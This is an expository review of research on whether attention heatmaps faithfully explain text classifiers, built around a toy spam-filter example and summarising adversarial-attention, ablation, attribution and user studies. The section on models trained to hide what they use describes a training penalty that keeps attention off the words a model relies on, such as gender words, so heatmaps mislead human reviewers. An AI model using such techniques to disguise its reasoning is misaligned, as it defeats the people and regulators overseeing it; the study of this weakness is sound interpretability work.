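With these other weights, the spam probability is still 0.66 in Classifier A and 0.54 in Classifier B. (Softmax would produce tiny weights instead of zeros.) The JSD from the original weights is 0.32 in both cases. So the weights can change by the same amount without changing the prediction, whether the original heatmap ranks the tokens correctly or almost backwards. Finding alternative weights therefore shows that the prediction doesn't determine the heatmap, but not that the heatmap is wrong.

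Jain and Wallace found one clear exception. When the model concluded that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only fairly similar weights. They suggest that a few tokens carry the evidence in these records. We can see why this would matter by supposing that one token k has a polarity score of a and all the others have a score of b. The total score is then

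S = α_k a + (1 − α_k) b = b + α_k (a − b),

so any other weights that produce the same S must give token k the same weight. If that weight is 0.9, only a tenth of the attention can move, and the JSD can't exceed 0.07. In a record without such a token, all the polarity scores may be similar, and attention can then move almost anywhere without changing S. This fits what Jain and Wallace found for patients without diabetes, where the search reached high JSDs.

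If we applied the edited message's attention weights to the original message's vectors, the score would change by Σ Δα_t s_t, which is the weight part of the flip. The shuffling and searching experiments also changed the score only through the weights, and in LSTMs these changes were often small. Many flips in LSTMs may therefore come mainly from the polarity part, which heatmaps don't show.

That conclusion is tentative, because the weights a model computes after an edit are neither shuffled nor chosen to preserve the prediction. Even a small change in the score due to the attention weights can also flip the label when the prediction is close to the threshold.

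The diabetes exception supports a more favourable reading of heatmaps. If one token carries the evidence and has most of the attention, replacing it with an abbreviation that wasn't in the model's training data could easily flip the label, but the original heatmap would still have highlighted the right token.

### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but object to the experiments with changed weights. They argue that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all the others, and that Jain and Wallace removed this dependence by choosing new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one of several explanations, so the existence of another doesn't make it false.

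Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs. The simplest gives every token the same weight throughout training. On IMDB, this lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.902 to 0.879. The drop was larger on the diabetes dataset (0.775 to 0.706) but tiny on AG News (0.964 to 0.960). They concluded that AG News and 20 Newsgroups are poor datasets for testing attention as explanation, because the models do almost as well there without learned attention weights, and left them out of the other tests.

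A classifier with equal attention weights can still flip its decision when one token is replaced, even though its heatmap would look the same before and after the edit. If a classifier gains almost nothing from attention, there is little reason to expect its heatmap to explain a flip.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models with different random seeds to measure how much attention varies between copies. Attention was surprisingly steady on SST, but it varied almost arbitrarily for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace had found very different weights for those patients, but that result is less impressive because retraining alone changes the weights a lot.

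The other two tests work together. In one, a simple network reads each word separately and has to use attention weights that someone supplies. In the other, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a second LSTM that imitates the first one's predictions while attending to different tokens. Its training minimises

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, and KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions that, unlike JSD, has no upper limit. A larger λ puts more pressure on the adversary to move its attention. They then gave the adversary's weights to the simple network as well. The F1 scores of the simple network were:

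| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM tends to attend to informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because weights based on a dictionary of positive and negative words would probably also help, without reflecting anything about the LSTM.

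A model can be trained to produce the alternative weights, at least up to a point. On IMDB, one adversary's attention weights had an average JSD of 0.405 from the originals, while its predictions had a TVD of only 0.014 and its F1 score was 0.906. Raising the JSD to nearly the maximum lowered F1 to about 0.89 on IMDB, but to about 0.65 on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easily attention weights can be changed. They also concede that their adversaries should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation.

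Both sides can use the IMDB result. The adversary that supplied those weights had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with them, well below its score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the adversary's attention is a worse explanation than the original's. But the adversary classified reviews just as well while attending to words of little use on their own. Presumably its LSTM had carried the evidence from the informative words to the positions it attended to. A heatmap of this model would highlight the wrong words even though its predictions were accurate.

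The objection that attention weights can't be separated from the rest of the model doesn't help defend heatmaps when the text itself changes. If an edit flips Classifier A's label but leaves its attention weights unchanged, the model has still computed both sets of weights in the normal way. The claim that attention is one explanation among several is more useful to a defender, but it gives no reason to expect that the token with the highest weight is the one whose replacement flips the label.

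None of these studies checked whether an adversarial model flips its decision on the same trivial edits as the model it imitates. If it did flip on the same edits, the two models would still highlight different words, so the most highlighted word couldn't explain those flips in both.

### Removing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what the encoder had already done to the words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the rest of the classifier. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. Some models attended to words, and others to vectors for whole sentences.

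In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, removing the sentence with the most attention flipped roughly 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removing that sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually affected the output more than removing the random one, so the weights contain some information about importance. But that sentence was rarely decisive by itself, even though these models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often repeated, as when several sentences in a question would each be enough to identify its topic as sports.

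They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should achieve this with few removals. They compared four rankings:

- random order
- the attention weights
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- the product of that gradient and the weight

For each of the 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient order flipped the decision sooner outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the models, the gradient order was faster for more than half of the texts.

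The polarity scores help explain this. With two labels, the derivative of S = Σ α_t s_t with respect to α_k is s_k, so the gradient order is the order of the polarity scores. In Classifier A, the gradient order starts with "£", and removing it flips the label immediately. The attention order starts with "win", "500" and "now". Removing these in turn raises the spam probability from 0.66 to 0.68, then to 0.88, and finally to more than 0.99, because only "£" remains.

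Decisions flipped much sooner in word-level models whose encoder combined only neighbouring words than in those with a recurrent encoder. They flipped sooner still in models without an encoder, where the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many positions.

These results make it risky to assume that the brightest token is the one that could flip a decision. But they don't measure how easily an edit could flip it. Serrano and Smith removed vectors after the encoder had run, so traces of the missing word could remain in the other vectors, whereas typing "pounds" for "£" removes the symbol before the encoder runs. A replacement also adds a token, which can support the other label. A decision that survives the removal of its brightest token might therefore still flip when an edit replaces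 a faint one.

### A score for the faithfulness of attention

Amini and Kosseim (2022) turned the adversary into a single score, AtteFa, in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* They trained it to change its attention as much as possible and its predictions as little as possible, with both goals on the same scale, so nobody has to choose a λ. The score is

AtteFa = min( (TVD / 0.5) / (JSD / 0.693), 1 ).

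Their TVD counts only one of the two output probabilities, so its maximum is 0.5, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the average change in the predicted probability. Most adversaries came close to the maximum JSD, so in practice AtteFa is roughly how much the probabilities change when the model has to attend elsewhere.

To check that the score behaves sensibly, Amini and Kosseim generated texts of 50 to 100 words in which most words are "something" and the rest are positive or negative words that match the label. They averaged the results over nine random seeds:

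| Texts | LSTM | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, 1 informative word | 0.030 | 0.815 |
| Generated, 10 informative words | 0.001 | 0.503 |
| Generated, all words informative | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| IMDB | 0.077 | 0.383 |
| Diabetes | 0.037 | 0.295 |

With a simple encoder and one informative word, the prediction fails if attention moves away from that word, because no other position holds the evidence. When every word is informative, the model can attend to any of them. With an LSTM, attention scores close to zero for faithfulness even when there is only one informative word. In Amini and Kosseim's example, a model decides whether "football is life" is about sport. Only "football" is informative, but an LSTM can put that information into the vector for "is" and attend to that instead.

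The LSTM's low score on diabetes seems to conflict with the exception that Jain and Wallace found. A likely reason is that the score averages over all test records, and about four-fifths of those are from patients without diabetes.

AtteFa describes a kind of model on a dataset, so it can't establish whether the heatmap of one flipped message can be trusted, but it does suggest when a heatmap deserves more trust. If "£" is the only strong evidence of spam and the encoder handles each token separately, the model has to give "£" some attention to use it. With an LSTM, the heatmap might highlight "500" instead. Amini and Kosseim tested only two-label tasks and single-head attention. They warn that the method doesn't transfer well to several heads, because an adversary could appear to change its attention by swapping the heads.

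### The case for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should defend attention as an explanation. If a developer wants to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, input attribution methods address that question directly. They typically cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one intermediate step, where each vector may already contain information from other tokens. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could just use the gradients. Attention isn't much more convenient either, because computing gradients takes one line of code.

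They also distinguish two quantities that matter for flips. Gradient scores measure sensitivity, while the gradient multiplied by the token's vector estimates saliency, or how much the token contributed to this prediction. A small change to a token can tip the decision even if the token contributed little, so a map of contributions alone could miss such a token.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attribution has limits. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, and a list of separate scores can't show how words work together. They also accept that attention could serve other goals, citing a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every attribution method relies on assumptions, such as which text to compare the input with, and that anyone presenting a heatmap should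 state them.

Bastings and Filippova describe two objections to how researchers had conducted the dispute. One came from Vashishth and colleagues, who questioned the focus on classifying single texts, where attention matters much less than in tasks such as translation. Making all the attention weights equal substantially damages a translation model. This objection limits what can be concluded from the experiments about attention in general, but the heatmaps at issue here come from text classifiers.

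Grimsley and colleagues objected that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change the attention in a neural network while keeping everything else the same. This objection doesn't apply to editing the text, since someone can replace "£" and leave the other words alone. The claim that this replacement caused the flip is therefore better supported than the claim that attention to "£" caused it.

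A later paper puts the case for attribution in mathematical terms. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a small transformer classifier with one layer. With one head, its output has the familiar form S = Σ α_t s_t, and the gradient with respect to the input vector of token t is

α_t [ W_vᵀθ + ((s_t − S) / √d) W_kᵀq ],

where W_v and W_k produce the values and keys, θ contains the output parameters, q is the classification token's query, and d is the number of dimensions in the query. The term with W_v describes how a tiny change in the token would alter its polarity score. The term with W_k describes how the change would alter the attention weights. They are the polarity part and the weight part of a flip, for an extremely small edit.

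Both terms are multiplied by α_t, so attention is somewhat informative. In this model, a token with almost no weight can't have a large gradient, which Lopardo and colleagues note can partly explain why attention and gradients correlate. But the heatmap omits everything inside the brackets, so a faint token such as "£" in Classifier A can matter more than a bright one.

They also worked out what LIME would report for long texts. LIME replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words, and with one head its score for a token is approximately

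(3/2)(α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t),

where α′_t and s′_t belong to the placeholder at the same position. A token with a polarity score of zero adds nothing to the first product, no matter how much attention it receives. In one example, taking either the average or the maximum attention over the heads made "popular" the most important word in a review, while LIME and all the gradient methods disagreed. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their proofs cover only one layer, and they caution that the relationship between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

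Some researchers prefer to combine the two approaches. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses attention weights to calculate Shapley values, which average what a token adds to different groups of other tokens. The paper defends the use of attention when the goal is "architectural faithfulness". That seems reasonable for studying how a model moves information around, but when an edit flips the label, tracing that information doesn't establish whether it caused the flip.

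### Attention in transformers can change the output

The 2019 experiments used attention layers close to the output, but in a transformer a change in a few self-attention weights can affect every later layer. Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*. Without changing the text, they blocked about 1% of the attention weights in selected heads of BERT. This flipped between 98.9% and 100% of BERT's correct answers on three multiple-choice tasks.

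On SST, the task closest to the spam filter, the figure was only 27.4%. The multiple-choice models were also inaccurate to begin with, at 40% to 65%, and even blocking weights at random flipped 62% to 88% of their correct answers. The SST result is easier to interpret because random blocking flipped just 0.6% there. Most small changes in attention didn't affect the predicted sentiment, but some carefully chosen ones did. Liong and colleagues suggest that BERT relies less on attention for sentiment because sentiment depends more on individual words.

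This is compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding, since some large changes in attention can be harmless while some small ones are not. A trivial edit could therefore flip a transformer's decision by changing a few attention weights. On SST, the successful changes involved fewer than ten weights per affected head on average. An averaged or last-layer heatmap could easily fail to show a change of that size.

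*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the explanatory role of attention as contested and sets a stricter test for models that generate text. It first verifies that an intervention has redistributed attention, by 16% to 24%, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Applying this test to a spam filter would require predicting whether moving attention away from a token makes the spam label more or less likely. In Classifier A, moving attention from "£" to the other tokens in proportion to their weights lowers the spam probability, while moving it away from "win" raises it slightly, and the heatmap gives no basis for predicting either direction.

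## Why the brightest token may not be the one that mattered

Classifier A's heatmap is misleading even though each of the classifier's vectors describes only one token. Most real classifiers use an encoder that mixes information between tokens, so a weight can matter a great deal to the prediction and still appear over the wrong word.

### Vectors that carry other words

Suppose a third filter, Classifier C, uses an encoder of this kind and has the same four weights as Classifier A for "win £ 500 now" (0.40, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20). The vector at "win" has a polarity score of 2 if the next token is "£" and 0.5 if it is "pounds". The vector at "£" or "pounds" scores 0, and the vectors at "500" and "now" each score −1.

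The original message scores 0.80 − 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.35, a spam probability of 0.59. After the edit, the score is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25, the probability is 0.44, and the label flips. All of the change in score occurs at "win", the brightest token, but it was caused by editing "£", the faintest. Setting the weight on "£" to zero and rescaling the others wouldn't reveal this. The probability would still be about 0.60, because the encoder copies the relevant information to "win" before the weights are applied.

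Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much mixing there is in BERT. They measured how strongly each vector e_j responds to a small change in each input token x_i, and expressed this as a share of the total:

c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖.

After the first layer, the token at a vector's own position contributed a median of only 30.6% to that vector. The median fell to 14.4% in the sixth layer and 10.7% in the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own. Close neighbours contributed the most on average, and in a message as short as "win £ 500 now" all the tokens are close neighbours.

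Mixing doesn't erase the original word, though. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the input tokens from the last layer's vectors, and it identified 93% of them. Labeling the vector at that position "win" is therefore reasonable, but the label leaves out most of what the vector depends on.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compared attention with the effect of each token on the prediction. Their small six-layer transformer read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure a token's effect, they replaced it with a placeholder for unknown tokens and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also tested rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and a related method called attention flow. This treats the weights as the capacities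 of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the classification token. The rank correlations with the measured effects were:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The plain weights were a good guide only in the first layer, before much mixing. In one example, changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction. This edit changes one token, the word that should decide the answer, but it isn't trivial because the correct verb changes too. Above the third layer, the classification token's attention was almost uniform, so a heatmap of the last layer could not have singled out "article". Rollout and attention flow both gave "article" a relatively high weight, but also highlighted "systems", a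 later noun the model should have ignored.

Attention rollout and attention flow may help less with a spam filter. Abnar and Zuidema compared these two methods and attention weights with gradient scores, using a small version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews. In the last layer, the correlations with gradient scores were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

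One likely reason is that attention weights are only part of what mixes the token vectors. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also account for the step that adds each layer's output to the existing vector and the rescaling that follows. They report that their explanations are more faithful than those from gradient-based methods. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that most such corrections still leave out important parts of each layer. Its method sets one token's value vector to zero but keeps its query and key, which removes the token's content without changing the attention pattern.

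### Large weights on short vectors

Even without mixing, a token with a large attention weight can contribute very little to a head's output. That output for token i is Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where α_ij is the attention weight and f multiplies the vector x_j by the head's value and output matrices. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore measures a token's contribution as ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, the length of the vector that enters the sum. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, half as much as a weight of 0.15 on a vector of length 4. In one of BERT's heads, the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

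With pooling attention, length puts a limit on what a token can add to the score:

|α_t s_t| = |θ · α_t h_t| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖α_t h_t‖.

The length of a token's vector is better for ruling tokens out than for finding the one that mattered. A bright token with a very short vector can't add much, but a long vector may not add much either, because it may point in a direction that θ gives no weight.

Separators and punctuation show the clearest mismatch between attention weight and contribution. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each stretch of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators 1/64 of the attention. In the deepest layers, many heads attended to periods and commas instead.

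Clark and colleagues think that attention to the separator serves as a "no-op" when a head's function doesn't apply to a word. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. From about the fifth layer on, changing how much attention separators received also made almost no difference to BERT's output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that a token can get a lot of attention but contribute little when its transformed vector is short. For separators, attention weight and vector length correlated at −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. The correlation was weaker for the classification token (−0.34) and for periods and commas (−0.25).

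These measurements come from BERT before it was trained to classify texts, but the pattern seems to survive that training. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) describes heads that paid more attention to certain kinds of words, such as negations, after training on a particular task. The weights on those words were still negligible compared with those on the separator and classification tokens. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) also concludes that separators and punctuation matter less to trained classifiers than their attention weights suggest.

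Effective attention, which Brunner and colleagues introduced, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions. If a text has many more tokens than that, some vectors must be combinations of others, and one can shift weight between them without changing the output. Infinitely many heatmaps are therefore compatible with the same prediction. This argument applies to most film reviews, but not to a text message of 20 tokens.

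When an edit replaces a word with a symbol, the risk of blaming the wrong token depends on the symbol. If someone replaces "and" with a comma, the comma may be bright in BERT's deeper layers even if it adds almost nothing to the attention heads' output, and a reader could easily blame it for a flip. There is less reason to discount a bright "£", because Kobayashi and colleagues put currency symbols in a large category of other tokens, where attention weight and vector length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

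The more likely error with "£" is to overlook a change in the length of its transformed vector. Across BERT's vocabulary, rarer words had longer transformed vectors. Even with special tokens and common punctuation excluded, rarity had a correlation of 0.69 with vector length, compared with 0.28 with attention weight. If "£" and "pounds" were not equally common in the training text, replacing one with the other may change the token's contribution more than its shade in the heatmap.

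### Attention sinks in current language models

Language models that generate text have the same problem in a more extreme form. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies of attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Strong delimiters and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

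A common explanation is that softmax forces every head's weights to add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, which adds a constant c to the denominator:

α_t = exp(score_t) / (c + Σ exp(score_j)).

If all the scores are very low, all the weights can then approach zero, and no token has to absorb the excess.

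Sinks can also appear in the middle of a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports three in a long answer by DeepSeek-14B, at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. All three, usually words of little meaning, behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22 and then became sinks. This is another reason a heatmap can depend on which layer is chosen. These later sinks are weak or absent in small base models.

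Sinks can affect how well a model works. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that removing the start token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it, even though many of the heads that attend to it are redundant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found structure in the short vectors of sinks in multimodal models, and warns that "low norm does not imply irrelevance". But helping the model work properly does not make a token a reason for calling a message spam.

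In a heatmap of "£900 prize waiting" from such a model, "£" may be bright only because it comes first, unless the software adds a start token. Moving the symbol to the middle of the message would help separate the effect of the symbol from the effect of its position.

Hiding the sink creates another problem. In this invented example, a head's weights change when someone replaces "£" with "pounds":

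| Token | Before | After | Before, without the start token | After, without the start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.90 | 0.60 | – | – |
| win | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £ / pounds | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| now | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After the edit, the head puts four times as much weight on the message, which could well affect the label. Hiding the start token and rescaling the rest makes the two heatmaps identical, while leaving it in produces one dark token and four that are barely visible. A figure beside the heatmap giving the total weight on special tokens would avoid both problems.

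### Shades without a direction

Attention weights are never negative, and they don't indicate which label a token supports. If you reverse the sign of θ in any classifier with pooling attention, along with any constant that the output layer adds, every score S becomes −S. A spam probability of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and every label flips. But every heatmap stays the same, because the attention weights don't depend on θ. The same is true of a transformer, because its output parameters come after all the attention layers.

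The brightest token may even support the label the model rejected, in which case a reader who took it as the reason for the decision would be wrong. After the edit to Classifier A's message, the label is "not spam" and the brightest token is "win". But "win" has a polarity score of 0.5 and all the other tokens have −1, so it is the only token that counts towards spam.

*Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (Feng, Lin and Ma, 2023) reports a model that predicted the wrong sentiment for a sentence that used "better" and "free" ironically. Both words usually expressed approval in the training texts, and the model gave them the most attention. It gave hardly any to "leave", which Feng and colleagues consider the critical word.

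This heatmap may be accurate, since the model could well have relied on "better" and "free". But the shading doesn't show that the model wrongly counted them as praise. The heatmap could have looked the same if the model had detected the irony and used the same two words as evidence of a complaint.

### What an average over heads hides

Different attention heads respond to different patterns. Clark and colleagues found one head in BERT that links the objects of verbs to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another that links words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, but no single head did well at grammar in general. Averaging a layer's 12 heads can therefore hide the only one that responds to "£", and averaging all 144 hides it even more.

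In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to tell biographies of surgeons from those of other physicians, using data in which gender was a strong clue. Words that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr.", received 13.9% of the classification token's attention on average across the heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most.

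Looking at every head separately can mislead too. With 144 heatmaps to choose from, a reader can probably find one that highlights "£" whether or not the symbol affected the decision. Clark and colleagues also found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. In such a head, "£" could be bright only because it is next to the token whose row the heatmap shows.

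A better approach is to learn which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did this for language models that answer questions or summarise texts. Their method gives each head a coefficient and scores a token as

score_i = Σ_h θ_h a_hi,

where a_hi is the attention that head h pays to token i while the model writes its answer. (These coefficients are unrelated to the output vector θ of a classifier.) To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked random sets of tokens in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and chose coefficients that predicted how the probability of the model's answer would change.

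In one example, Phi-3.5-mini generated the length of a player's shortest field goal from a report of an American football game. The average over heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while the learned combination highlighted tokens clearly related to the answer. Across several tasks, the learned combination performed about as well as methods that require dozens of new removals for each text. The plain average was much less accurate for Phi-3.5-mini, though earlier work had found it effective for some models.

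These results suggest that attention weights contain useful evidence about which tokens matter, and that averaging can discard it. But the method needed the equivalent of 64,000 runs of the model to learn which heads to rely on. The coefficients are also fixed for each model, so they may not suit a message where an unusual head determines the label. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on generated answers, and a classifier would need its own coefficients.

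### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could deliberately keep a model's attention off the words it relies on. They chose a list of words for each of four tasks and added a penalty to the training objective. If A is the total attention on the listed words, the penalty is

−λ log(1 − A).

The training penalty for attention to a chosen set of words is zero if those words receive no attention and grows without limit as their total share of attention, A, approaches 1. Because the penalty is part of training, the model itself learns to produce the misleading weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained model would compute doesn't apply.

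Besides the surgeon task, the classifiers had to identify a person's gender from a biography, judge the sentiment of a film review that had an irrelevant sentence added, and predict whether a university accepted a student from a reference letter. The results for BERT, with attention averaged over heads, were:

| Task | Listed words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy (attention) | With the penalty: accuracy (attention) |
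|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender | gender words | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment | the whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |
| Acceptance | rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% (2.6%) | 76.2% (under 0.1%) |

The most striking result is in the sentiment row, where the penalised model paid almost no attention to the review. A heatmap would have shaded only an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Without the review, the model could only guess, so its 90.9% accuracy must have come from the review's words, which the heatmap would have left pale. Penalising the head with the most attention instead of the average across heads worked just as well, so checking the heads one by one would not have revealed the deception.

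The penalty didn't work for every model. On the sentiment task, it lowered a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, and a simple model that handles each word separately fell to chance under the stronger penalty. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to both satisfy the penalty and stay accurate.

Mixing and vector length explain how some of the models could identify gender with little attention on the gender words. To test for mixing, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on those words to zero in models they had trained to do this. The LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so it must have moved the information to other positions. The simple model can't do that, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. During training, it had instead made the vectors of the gender words much longer. With the weaker penalty, it gave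 those words only 3.4% of the attention, down from 99.2%, and was still 99.4% accurate.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether people would notice by showing three graduate students heatmaps from three LSTMs. Each model separated surgeons from physicians with about 96% accuracy, and each student saw 50 biographies per model. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention and 0% of those from the penalised model. They rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the ordinary model 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised one 2.67.

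The third model was an adversary like those Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained. The students saw no influence of gender in this model either, but they rated its highlights only 1.00 because most of its attention went to a single uninformative word. The penalised model was more convincing because it still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine".

The study was very small, with only three students, though they agreed almost perfectly. It also didn't measure how often gender changed a prediction. The LSTM's accuracy was still 93.3% without gender words, so "no influence" could be the right answer for many of the biographies, though not for all of them. Replacing "Ms." with "Mr." and checking whether the prediction flipped would have shown gender's influence better than any of the heatmaps.

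An ordinary developer has no reason to add such a penalty, so these results don't show how often heatmaps mislead by accident. They matter most when someone has an incentive to mislead, such as a company that must convince a regulator that its hiring software ignores gender.

### What readers take from a heatmap

According to Sun, the most common highlight explanations still give each token one score, so it matters how people interpret them. People can find even meaningless highlights persuasive. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022) showed participants predictions with highlighted words, which for some predictions were chosen at random. Participants scored a point for agreeing with a prediction that had genuine highlights or disagreeing with one that had random highlights. They averaged 6.43 out of 10, where guessing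 would give 5. The paper suggests that people make up a connection between a prediction and the highlighted words.

A reader who sees "prize" highlighted in a message labelled as spam can easily think of a reason for it. This would be a particular problem after a trivial edit, because if the label flips and "prize" stays highlighted, the reader may find a reason for that too.

How the software draws the heatmap also affects how people read it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) points out that a longer word has a larger coloured area. "Pounds" has six times as many characters as "£", so it could look more important with the same weight. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies found distortions from word length, and its own user study found that a word's perceived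 importance changes when the words next to it are highlighted. An edit that darkens a token's neighbour could therefore change how readers judge both tokens, even if the token's own weight stays the same.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports a larger study, in which 180 participants looked at a network that identifies birds in photographs. Compared with no explanation, what the paper calls attention maps didn't significantly improve people's trust in the network or their ability to predict when it would be right. The study offers no direct evidence about attention heatmaps for text, because it used images and because the maps came from five methods, including LIME and one based on averaged gradients, none of which displays attention weights.

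People found explanations much more useful when they described what change to the image would have led to a different answer. They rated these 7.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the five kinds of map. If that carries over to text, showing people that "£" and "pounds" lead to different labels may help them more than a heatmap of either message.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested real attention weights on text in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study. They saw a transformer's prediction and its probability, and in most conditions they also saw the abstract shaded by the last layer's attention, averaged over heads. The experts rated how helpful the highlights were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages that the paper compares in detail ranged from 1.57 to 2.58. They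 rated the helpfulness of the probability above 4 on average.

Bars under the words were less popular than shading, although people can judge lengths more precisely than shades. These results show only how helpful the highlights seemed to five people in one field, so they don't test faithfulness. The high rating for the probability is another reason to print it next to a heatmap.

Few studies let people make the edits themselves. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one where participants edit a text to lower a classifier's confidence and see the prediction and explanation update as they type. This design fits the £ sign problem better because it tests whether highlights help people predict an edit's effect, not just whether they like the highlights.

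### When highlights deserve more trust

Heatmaps do find the important words in some models that nobody has trained to deceive. Pruthi and colleagues' results before they added the penalty give a rough idea of when this happens:

| Task | Listed words as a share of the text | Attention, simple model | Attention, LSTM | Attention, BERT (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.6% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
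| Surgeon or physician | 6.5% | 51.4% | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Acceptance | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

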